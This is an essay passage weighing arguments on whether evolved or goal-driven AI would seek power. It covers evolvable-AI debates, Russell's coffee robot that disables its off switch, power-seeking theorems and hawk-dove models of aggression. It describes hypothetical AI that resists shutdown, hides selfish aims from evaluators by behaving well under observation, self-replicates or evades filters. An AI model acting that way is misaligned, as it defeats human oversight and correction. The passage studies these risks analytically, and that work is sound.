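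They take seriously the worry that market competition could push developers the other way. Their main counterexamples are aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines lose passengers when they seem unsafe, and the security failures behind the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but they are less reassuring about AI that harms people other than the customer, since a firm might willingly use an AI that cheats the firm's rivals.

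Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor and is much harder to understand. They answer that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked. The farmers did get unpleasant surprises, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. But their selection still wasn't the blind kind that favours selfishness.

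Unlike a potato, an intelligent AI that understood the selection criteria could behave well while people were watching and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich think this objection to their view is close to circular, because a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. They say deception would count as a Darwinian explanation only if each generation became slightly more selfish than the last and the designers never managed to select against it.

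Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen without breeders. They expect that AI systems competing for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations would develop animal-like agency, and might then strive for dominance and aggressively resist anyone who tried to switch them off. In Quillette, Boudry calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures". AI could become subject to this selection by "going feral", or copying itself without human supervision, as computer viruses do.

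Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory, and the winners program its 3D printers to make their offspring. The army built the wall and the factory, but it does not score the robots or choose which to copy. Boudry and Friederich say it is hard to rule out someone setting up such a tournament on purpose.

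The robots in Robotic Park have to survive and take control of the factory that makes new robots. In a genetic algorithm, the breeder controls reproduction, so programs only have to score well to be copied.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote about evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They defined it as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They contrasted a breeder scenario, where people control selection and copying, with an ecosystem scenario, where nobody does.

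In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry and quotes their examples at length. Their breeder examples are methods that repeatedly vary and select prompts or whole models. Their ecosystem example is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copied themselves, competed for memory and processing time, and evolved parasites. They think some current methods are edging towards the ecosystem scenario, and point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the result does anything new and useful. This process also makes the system better at writing code, and therefore at improving itself.

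Boudry replies that people chose the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores its agents mainly on two sets of programming problems, and these scores largely determine which agents produce offspring. None of the agents copies itself in the wild. By the definition both sides use, he is right that this is breeding. Whether it is moving towards something else depends on how much of the process the system might later take over, and its present tests can't show that.

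The two sides disagree more deeply about whether domestication is a good comparison. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farmers select for traits such as milk and grain yield, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in control. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and superior cognitive capacity is what allows people to control animals. Boudry answers that developers have made chess computers more capable for decades without making them harder to control. His example shows that skill can grow without any drive to escape, but it is weak evidence about a system that writes software and deals with people, because a chess engine's skill gives it no leverage over its operators.

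Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about what happens when many people can copy and modify the same AI. In open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, users and hobbyists do much of the selecting, and the three think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval crop and dog breeding, in which thousands of people made choices without coordinating, but the selection was still not blind. He suggests that users' differing tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on a single selfish type.

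That may well be true of AI as a whole, but even a single lineage could do damage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that platforms may select AI for its ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select it for attack, even if the original company selected it for docility. Boudry accepts this and attributes the harm to the people doing the selecting, as with tobacco companies that made cigarettes more addictive. His point matters for deciding whom to blame, but the resulting AI would be no less aggressive.

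The speed of AI evolution is another reason they disagree. AI can inherit improvements that its predecessors acquired, and it can improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Steels as calling the potential speed "deeply alarming". Rob Brooks, discussing the paper in Stuff, explains that a language model might predict what it needs in order to replicate, then find and incorporate the code for it, much as bacteria pick up genes from each other. Boudry and Friederich argue that such directed change makes AI evolution less Darwinian. But directed change also moves a population faster towards whatever the selection criterion rewards, so it is reassuring only if that criterion is good.

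Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say the reproduction of AI must stay under complete, centralised human control. They compare partial control to antibiotics, which favour the bacteria best able to resist them. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents should probably be illegal, but he expects some AI to go feral eventually anyway. He thinks the result would look like the long contest between malware and antivirus software, with docile AI helping to hunt down the feral kind. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The malware comparison depends on the defenders keeping pace, as he acknowledges by making an exception for an AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

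### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry also published a commentary in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but argued that the paper overstated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, invoking the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports cost-effective precautions, including the ban on self-replicating agents that Boudry already favours, but gives no reason to think that the danger is close.

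Their most important argument is that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. As AI becomes more complex, they say, evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning people will have to judge a system by its outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare disasters. If a program fails catastrophically in one situation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw, and selection can't remove the flaw if it doesn't affect the program's score.

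Farmers also judged their animals by outward behaviour, so this doesn't by itself distinguish AI from cattle. The difference is probably in the consequences. A dangerous bull injures the people near it, whereas every copy of a program shares the same flaw, and the copies may be running worldwide. Boudry gives a partial answer in his essay, arguing that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which selects against deception. He also doubts that current models really deceive anyone, since they learned from human writing and will continue a story about a rogue AI in character. But companies can only select against deception they detect, which is the difficulty Müller and colleagues raise.

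The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, or copied themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make the ecosystem scenario possible. This narrows the disagreement, because copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions.

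The paper had warned of a coming "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues conceded that AI may still be at an early stage. They said the similarity they meant was that scientists knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease in advance, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

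In a letter published eight days later, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) asked how a regulator would know which scenario it was looking at. They proposed checking each deployment for five things: whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its memories, tools or code persist in later versions, whether it has ways to vary, what selection pressures act on it, and what access it has to the outside world. They would require developers to keep lineage records, run agents in sandboxes and prevent them from acquiring cloud resources or deploying themselves. Their proposal is more practical than arguing about whether AI development as a whole counts as Darwinian.

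### When the breeder wants dominance

A breeder who scores programs on dominance can fully control their copying and still produce the dangerous trait. Boudry and Friederich recognise this and say that if an army selected AI systems for lethality, the systems would count as domesticated, because people controlled their reproduction. They make the same point about fighting dogs, which breeders selected for viciousness and which sometimes endanger their owners.

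Control over copying lets the breeder limit the number of programs, keep them off the internet and stop the experiment, but it does not make the surviving programs milder. A sealed breeding run could satisfy most of the thresholds that Rana and Singh propose, with no cloud access, signed versions and complete lineage records, and still produce programs that excel at overpowering others. Their assessment would record the selection pressure, so a regulator could notice the problem, but someone would then have to judge the selection criterion itself.

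A breeder might try to limit dominance to approved targets. Breeders of fighting dogs want aggression towards other animals or strangers but not towards the owner. A designer could similarly award a point for each rival beaten and subtract ten for each order disobeyed. In the training arena, this should favour programs that beat rivals and obey orders. But the designer can't tell from the score whether a program obeys because it treats its operator differently from a rival, or because it has never yet benefited from disobeying. The limits of judging by outward behaviour therefore matter more when breeding for dominance than when breeding for docility.

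Breeding for dominance also weakens Boudry and Friederich's answer to the worry about deception. They call that worry circular because nobody has given the system selfish aims to hide in ordinary AI development. If generations of selection for dominance had produced such aims, the worry would no longer be circular. A program intelligent enough to understand its situation might then have a reason to mislead the breeder, as well as practice at beating opponents. Such a program would have to be much more sophisticated than the simple ones that genetic algorithms usually breed, and the argument assumes that selection for dominant behaviour would produce an aim and not just a habit.

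The rival theories make similar predictions about behaviour. Hendrycks would expect aggression because aggressive programs leave more copies, and Boudry would expect it because the breeder selected for it. Neither theory implies that the aggression comes from a will to dominate. Selfishness in Hendrycks's sense requires no motive. Boudry and Friederich call a self-aware AI selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, and a contest that rewards beating rivals doesn't necessarily reward having that goal.

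If such programs escaped, their breeding would probably still matter. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets but, unlike wolves, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people had bred to be friendly. The reader took this as a hopeful sign that AI bred for docility would keep much of it after escaping. By the same reasoning, AI bred for dominance would escape with the traits its breeder had selected.

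## The view that control is sought as a means to other goals

Control is useful for so many purposes that a program might take it even if nobody had ever rewarded it for dominance. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued on these grounds that an AI with harmless goals can still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. They include self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. A system would have these drives because it has a goal, so it wouldn't need ancestors that competed for mates.

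The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In his version, some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Money is an everyday example. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a system that only wanted to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

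Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants, and calls this the orthogonality thesis. But he finds it alarming, because an intelligent machine could want almost anything and still find power useful for getting it.

### The coffee robot

Russell's standard example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the 2019 Facebook exchange about Zador and LeCun's article in which he described it. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If pressing the button doesn't reduce its reward, the robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing it, however unlikely the person is to switch it off. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation and stressed that the robot has no hatred,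 desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

In a gentler version, the button disables only the off switch. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and disabling the switch uses time and battery worth 0.01. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it disables the switch. A robot that chooses the higher expected value will disable the switch, for a gain of 0.09. If the designer subtracts more than 0.09 for tampering, the robot will leave the switch alone.

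Neither total includes any value for staying on or having control. The switch matters only because disabling it raises the chance of coffee from 0.9 to 1. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Raising the probability of success is one account, and it fits this case well. But the robot won't always disable the switch. If the chance of a shutdown were 0.001, doing so would lose ten times as much value as it gained.

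### What LeCun, Zador and Russell disagreed about

Most of the replies to Russell amount to changing one of the numbers.

| Change to the example | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The robot has already delivered the coffee | 0 | −0.01 |
| Tampering carries a penalty of 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| One attempt in ten fails, and people then shut the robot down | 0.90 | 0.89 |
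| The robot has to bring a cup on each of 1,000 mornings | about 9 | 999.99 |

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee. This is true if it only has to bring one cup, but a robot that has to bring one every morning nearly always has more cups left to deliver. If there is a one-in-ten chance each morning that someone will switch it off for good, it can expect to deliver about nine cups. Disabling the switch is then worth about 990 cups, so a penalty of 0.1 makes no difference.

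LeCun thought that nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without "safeguard terms", which in this example are penalties for tampering. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but carmakers fit brakes. If a safeguard failed, he expected people to add new terms to the objective or build a second machine specialised in neutralising the first.

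Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the robot's best plan, since they might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. In the example, even a one-in-ten risk of failure makes tampering a bad bet. He said that killing humans to get coffee is a solution only in the sense that 642 and −638 are a solution to X + Y = 4. He added that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he and others are trying to prevent. Zador's point about killing is good, but his force field would give the robot the control that worried Russell.

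Russell's main answer to LeCun was that designers don't know every penalty they need. Suppose they subtract 0.1 for disabling the switch, but the robot loses only 0.02 by locking the kitchen door behind it so that nobody can reach the switch. It then gets 0.98, which is still more than 0.9. The designers can penalise locking doors too, but only if they foresee it. Russell compared the missing penalties to what economists call externalities, which are harms to things that an objective leaves out.

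LeCun and Russell argued about whether this had already happened. LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier. Russell replied that the company must have put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun said this was unremarkable because societies correct bad incentives all the time. He also said that existential threats have to be explicitly designed, and Russell offered climate change as a counterexample.

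By the end, LeCun thought they might agree on several points, including that people must be able to update a machine's objective because nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective people couldn't change. The coffee example suggests how that might happen. If an update would make the robot fetch less coffee, then under its current objective the update is like a partial shutdown, and the robot may have the same reason to block it. Bostrom includes goal preservation in his list for this reason, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

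The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing badly specified objectives, but that Russell, given the stakes, was not. This summary probably gives both sides too much credit, since neither had a way to estimate the percentage.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and asked how else to explain why orangutans don't dominate each other. But an orangutan that lives mostly alone has little to gain from controlling others, so the instrumental argument doesn't predict that it would try. In the coffee example, the strength of the subgoal depends on how much is at stake.

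A better defence of LeCun appeared a few weeks later in the essay *Fetch The Coffee!*. It distinguishes a coffee-fetching appliance, which has a fixed routine and couldn't do much harm, from a general servant that can follow almost any request. Such a servant has to work out for itself that it should bring the coffee now, unfrozen, and by a direct route. It would be odd if it understood all that but not that it shouldn't kill anyone on the way. Thorstad (2026) reports a small test of this kind in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

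This makes the crudest misunderstandings less likely. But a commenter on the essay objected that a servant could understand a request perfectly and still maximise something else, such as the number of requests it satisfies. It might prefer to create beings whose requests are very easy to satisfy. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is also better evidence of what it understands than of what it would do with a real laboratory.

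### Counting the goals that favour power

The coffee robot shows that one goal can make control worthwhile, but instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked whether the worry that AI would seek control comes from treating machines as if they were human, as Pinker, Zador and LeCun thought, or from the structure of the situations that agents face.

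They studied optimal policies, meaning rules of action that earn the most reward possible in a given environment. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and wrote it in capitals to mark the technical sense:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the agent's present state s, V\*(s, γ) is the most total reward it can get from s onward, including R(s), and γ is the discount on later rewards. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change its present state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

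Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one end state and the right path to three, and the agent stays forever in the one it reaches. Each end state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and only these rewards count. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best for three-quarters of the goals drawn this way. The right path also has more POWER, because an agent that goes right can take the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, while one that goes left gets a single draw, which averages 1/2.

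The theorem applies even when the rewards aren't random. For example, a goal with a reward of 1 for the left end state and 0 for the other three clearly favours the left. Shuffling the rewards among the four states gives four versions of this goal, and three of them favour the right. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any goal, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one and some further conditions hold.

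Shutdown is usually like the left path, because an agent that is off stays in one state forever. In Pac-Man, a player that runs into a ghost ends on a "game over" screen, while one that stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues showed that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death in the game, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's actual scoring. They conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

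That last step goes well beyond the proof. POWER measures how much an agent can do, so an agent alone on an island could have a lot of it with nobody to dominate. Turner and colleagues said that they didn't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. More POWER isn't always better for the agent either. In one of their examples, there are three end states, and the agent can either keep all three within reach or give up one of them. Keeping all three gives it more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but is best for only a third of random goals, because for the rest it is a detour.

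The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally in a fixed, finite environment that it can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relaxed the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Their result covers many decision-makers that a change of parameter can redirect towards different outcomes, including any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner still predicted only that trained policies would tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on.

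He has since come to consider it a misconception that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, and now describes reward as a signal that reshapes a network during training. A network rewarded for coffee during training may therefore not be trying to maximise coffee, and we can't infer its goal from a count of reward functions. LeCun had made a related point in 2019, saying that AI systems are trained in advance and then carry out their tasks without regard to the objective.

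### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks the usual argument confuses two claims. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he grants that many things would be useful to have, but denies that it must therefore be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way. The coffee example already accounts for the downsides of tampering, but a bare list of useful things leaves out the downsides of pursuing them.

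Gallow then asked what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. In a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, he found a bias towards those that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, and averages of random numbers are seldom extreme, so a gamble is less likely to have the highest value. In one illustration with three acts, the probabilities of choosing them were about 38%, 33% and 29%, so no choice was close to certain. This bias doesn't necessarily favour survival, since a disruptive AI might leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting itself down.

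Gallow also found biases towards keeping one's desires and towards having more choices later. The second bias fits the fork, where the right path leads to a further choice. But he found no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. His results differ from those of Turner and colleagues partly because their model attaches rewards to states and can leave out how the agent got there, while his agent can care about that too. For example, an AI that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to stop to seize a supercomputer.

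Both approaches start from goals that nobody chose. Bales and colleagues object that real goals will depend on what designers intend and how they train their systems, so we should ask whether power helps with those particular goals. Thorstad makes the same objection by noting that he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Shuffling his values could reverse that preference, and if blackmail and murder were added to the options, most of the shuffled versions of him would prefer a crime, but none of this makes him more likely to commit one.

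Thorstad also shows how much the counting depends on how the model is drawn. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is now the best choice for most goals. If agents would in fact enter it, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they would not, because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will do. The second answer seems right. Even at the simple fork, dividing the left end state into three slightly different ones would cut the right path's share of random goals from three-quarters to a half.

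An agent that seeks power as a means to other goals may still limit how much it seeks. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor. In the coffee example, concern for people can outweigh the gain from control, just as the penalty for tampering can, but a weak concern won't if the stakes are high enough.

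So the theorem doesn't establish that most AI systems will seek power, and Turner and colleagues never said that it did. None of these criticisms refutes Russell's narrower point. If an agent pursues a goal effectively, and taking control would do more to help than to hinder that goal, the agent has a reason to take control whether or not it likes having it.

### What this means for a breeder who scores something else

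Bales and colleagues note that people might give AI systems power-seeking goals on purpose, and then the danger wouldn't depend on instrumental convergence. A breeder who rewards dominance is trying something close to that. The convergence argument matters more for a breeder who doesn't reward dominance and assumes the programs therefore won't seek it.

Suppose someone breeds coffee robots with a genetic algorithm and scores them only on coffee delivered. The off switch interrupts one trial in ten. Robots that disable it average 0.99 and the rest average 0.9, so if copying is proportional to score, the ratio of disablers to others grows by 10% per generation. Ignoring luck, crossover and new mutations, disablers would go from 1% of the population to half of it in about 48 generations. Russell's robot compares 0.99 with 0.9 before it acts, but these robots don't need to compare anything, because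 those that disable the switch are copied more often. The instruction to disable it could be a single bit in a lookup table like the one in the toy run.

The argument about the switch also applies to rivals. For example, two programs might compete in an arena with 100 units of food, each able to gather 80 in the time available. If they share the arena, they get 50 each. A program that first shuts a gate on its rival loses the time it needs to gather 10 units but still collects 70, so selection favours shutting the gate. With 200 units of food, each program could gather its full 80, and shutting the gate would only lower its score. The fitness function counts only food in both cases, so controlling a rival helps a program only when the two are competing for the same food.

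The winner in the crowded arena would behave dominantly, but it might have no motive concerning its rivals. If it kept shutting the gate when there was enough food for everyone, that could just be habit. Bales and colleagues describe a trained agent that learned to collect shields because they protected it from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. A breeder who noticed the gate-shutting could subtract points for it, as LeCun recommends, or put more food in the arena.

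## When a fitness function favours aggression

Doubling the food in the arena turned gate-shutting from a winning move into a losing one. Biologists in the 1970s worked on a similar puzzle, which was why animals of the same species fight much less fiercely than one would expect if natural selection simply favoured winners. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and a mule deer buck won't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The usual explanation was that all-out fighting would be bad for the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection for the good of the species was strong enough to explain this restraint, and looked for a reason why an individual would leave more offspring by holding back.

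### Hawks and doves

The hawk-dove game is the simplest version of their model. Two animals compete for a prize worth 4 points. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury loses it 10 points. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares the prize with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of gaining 4 points or losing 10, so each averages −3 points.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
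|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −3 | 4 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 2 |

A single hawk among doves gets 4 from every encounter while the doves get 2 from each other, so hawks spread and meet each other more often. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk averages −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p and a dove averages 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. The two are equal when p = 0.4. Hawks do better below that share and doves do better above it, so the population settles at 40% hawks.

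Everyone then averages 1.2. A population of doves would average 2 each, but it can't last, because the first hawk to appear would do twice as well as its neighbours.

If an injury subtracts only 3 points, two hawks that fight average 0.5 each. That beats the 0 that a dove gets against a hawk, so fighting is now the better choice against either opponent, and hawks take over. Each hawk then averages a quarter of what a dove would get in a population of doves. In general, if the loss from injury, C, exceeds the prize, V, hawks settle at V/C of the population, and otherwise they take over.

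So more dangerous fights can leave everyone better off, as noted in *Rapid environmental change in games*. Raising the cost from 10 to 20 halves the share of hawks and lifts the average score from 1.2 to 1.6. A larger prize can have the opposite effect. With a prize of 8 and a cost of 10, hawks make up 80% of the population and the average score falls to 0.8. A breeder who raised the reward for winning might therefore get more fighting and lower scores.

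Maynard Smith and Price's own, more elaborate model simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for winning, −100 for a serious injury, and a 10% chance that any dangerous attack would cause one. Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other, while an animal that retreated from the first dangerous attack would have averaged 19.5 against them. The most stable strategy was Retaliator, which fought harmlessly but hit back if its opponent attacked dangerously. Retaliators averaged 29 against each other, and a hawk that invaded them averaged −18.1. Restraint was stable in this model because the restrained animals could punish an attacker.

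Maynard Smith and Price also identified two changes that would make Hawk stable. One was raising the chance of injury from 10% to 90% per attack, because whoever struck first would then usually win. The other was penalizing retreat as heavily as injury, which would suit a species whose members fight once in their lives and whose chance of having offspring depends entirely on the result. The second change closely matches a common kind of genetic algorithm. If each program plays one match and the algorithm deletes the loser, a program that backs off unharmed does no better than one that fights and loses.

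Simulated contests often involve no injury. Maynard Smith and Price also modelled contests of this kind, in which the animal that persists longer gets the prize and both lose fitness the longer the contest lasts. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival can always wait slightly longer. The stable rule is to pick a time at random, so that the fitness x an animal is willing to lose follows the distribution p(x) = (1/v)e^(−x/v), where v is the value of the prize. With a prize of 4, each contestant wins half the time, for an average gain of 2, but also loses an average of 2 by waiting. Together they lose as much as the prize is worth, even without injury.

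None of these outcomes is quite what biologists mean by dominance. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2013) defines a dominance relation as one in which one animal persistently plays hawk and the other persistently plays dove, which fits Drews's definition. When 40% of the population are hawks, 48% of random meetings pair a hawk with a dove, but once hawks have taken over, none do. So the conditions that favour aggression most strongly may produce a population in which no animal ever yields.

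A reputation for recklessness could make opponents yield again. The best response to a hawk is to retreat at once, so an animal gains by looking like one. But if many animals bluff, others gain by challenging them. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that a reckless animal could solve this problem with a signal that others can't fake. They cited the male elephant in musth as a possible example. Musth is a periodic frenzy during which a dark fluid runs down his face. Other elephants avoid him, and he may keep a higher rank for a while afterwards.

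### Harming yourself to harm a rival more

So far, each animal's score has counted only its own gains and losses. A score that also counts what happens to the animal's rivals favours aggression much more.

An act might lower the score of the program performing it by 1 point and one rival's score by 3. If fitness is the program's own score, the act lowers fitness by 1, and in a large population selection works against it. If fitness is the margin in a two-player contest, the act raises fitness by 2. If fitness is the program's score minus the average of all the others in a population of N, the rival's loss lowers that average by 3/(N − 1), so the act changes fitness by −1 + 3/(N − 1).

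| Population size | Change in relative score |
|---|---|
| 2 | +2 |
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −0.97 |

The attack is a net benefit to the attacker only if there are fewer than four programs. In a larger population, the attacker alone makes the sacrifice, but the bystanders get most of the benefit because they also move up relative to the victim.

A large population doesn't protect against every kind of harm, though. If a program lost 1 point by the act but took 3 from every rival, it would gain 2 points relative to the others' average, whatever the population size. The program that locked the only door to the rest of the map was doing something like this. A large population therefore discourages attacking individual rivals much more than blocking everyone's access to something they need.

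Small populations can also reward harm when the breeder never intended to compare programs. A genetic algorithm has a limited number of places to fill, so more copies of one program mean fewer places for the others. If four programs have 10 points each and are copied in proportion to score, each has a 25% chance at every draw. If one then attacks another, the attacker's score falls to 9 and the victim's to 7, and the attacker's chance is 9/36, which is still 25%. With three programs, the same attack would raise the attacker's chance from 33.3% to 34.6%. With five, it would lower it from 20% to 19.6%. The threshold is the same as before, although the score counts only a program's own points.

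Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended Maynard Smith's idea of a stable strategy to small populations. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's definition to small sets of players, such as the countries of one region. They found that evolution would favour players who fight rather than accept some peaceful divisions that an ordinarily self-interested player would accept.

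### Hamilton's and Wilson's accounts of spite

Biologists call it spite when an animal harms itself to harm another more. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton explained it with the same rule, rb > c, that explains kindness to relatives. The benefit b is negative when the act does harm, so the rule can hold only if the relatedness r is negative too. Biologists measure relatedness against the population average, so r is negative for an animal that shares fewer of the actor's genes than a randomly chosen member of the population does.

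If the average includes the actor, the actor's relatedness to a random other member of a population of N is −1/(N − 1). With b = −3 and c = 1, Hamilton's rule becomes 3/(N − 1) > 1, so N must again be below 4. The relative score and the genetic argument are two ways of doing the same calculation.

*An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a 1979 letter by Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker, recounts that Hamilton expected spite to evolve where animals aim it at those less related to them than average. Jared Verner had suggested that birds might hold larger territories than they need in order to keep others out, whoever they were. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) reports that the mathematical models that followed allowed such indiscriminate spite only to a small extent and only in small populations. *Prejudice driven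 spite* (2025) reached a similar result in a model of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Under strong selection, spite became rarer as the population grew.

Edward O. Wilson explained spite differently, as a favour to a third party. An animal harms a rival, and the animal's relatives benefit because they have less competition. In a genetic algorithm the relatives would be copies of the same program, and the benefit could be large if programs can tell copies from strangers. Suppose a share p of a large population carries an instruction to attack only programs that lack it, and each attack again lowers the attacker's fitness by 1 and the victim's by 3. Each carrier loses 1 and each of the others loses an average of 3p/(1 − p). Carriers lose less than the others once they make up more than a quarter of the population,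 however large it is.

Below a quarter, selection works against the instruction, so it could spread only by luck or alongside a useful trait. Genetic algorithms make this fairly easy, since a program that scores well early can fill a large part of the population with its copies within a few generations. The calculation also assumes that copies recognise each other reliably, which simple programs can do only if the arena gives them some identifying feature to detect.

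### Who competes for each place

Spite can spread in a very large population if the algorithm decides each replacement by comparing two opponents. Morgan and Steiglitz showed this by changing the selection rule in the hawk-dove game. In the standard model, a strategy spreads if it does better than the population average. They added a pairwise comparison, in which two individuals fight and the one that does worse may switch to the other's strategy. They gave this comparison a weight α between 0 and 1, and the standard comparison a weight of 1 − α.

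When the prize (V) is smaller than the injury cost (C), the share of hawks settles at (V/C) × (1 + α)/(1 − α), until hawks take over the whole population at α = (C − V)/(C + V). With a prize of 4 and a cost of 10, 40% are hawks at α = 0 and 60% at α = 0.2, and everyone is a hawk from α = 3/7 (about 0.43). Morgan and Steiglitz checked the formula by simulating 1,000 individuals with a prize of 0.4 and a cost of 0.6. Hawks settled at 667 when α was 0 and at 815 when it was 0.1, and they took over when it was 0.2 and 0.4.

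When only the pairwise comparison counts, the penalty for injury has no effect. Two hawks still average −3 each, but the expected margin between them is zero, and a hawk beats a dove by 4. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 would make no difference. A designer who hopes to discourage fighting by penalising injuries therefore has to score programs on their own losses as well as on the margin.

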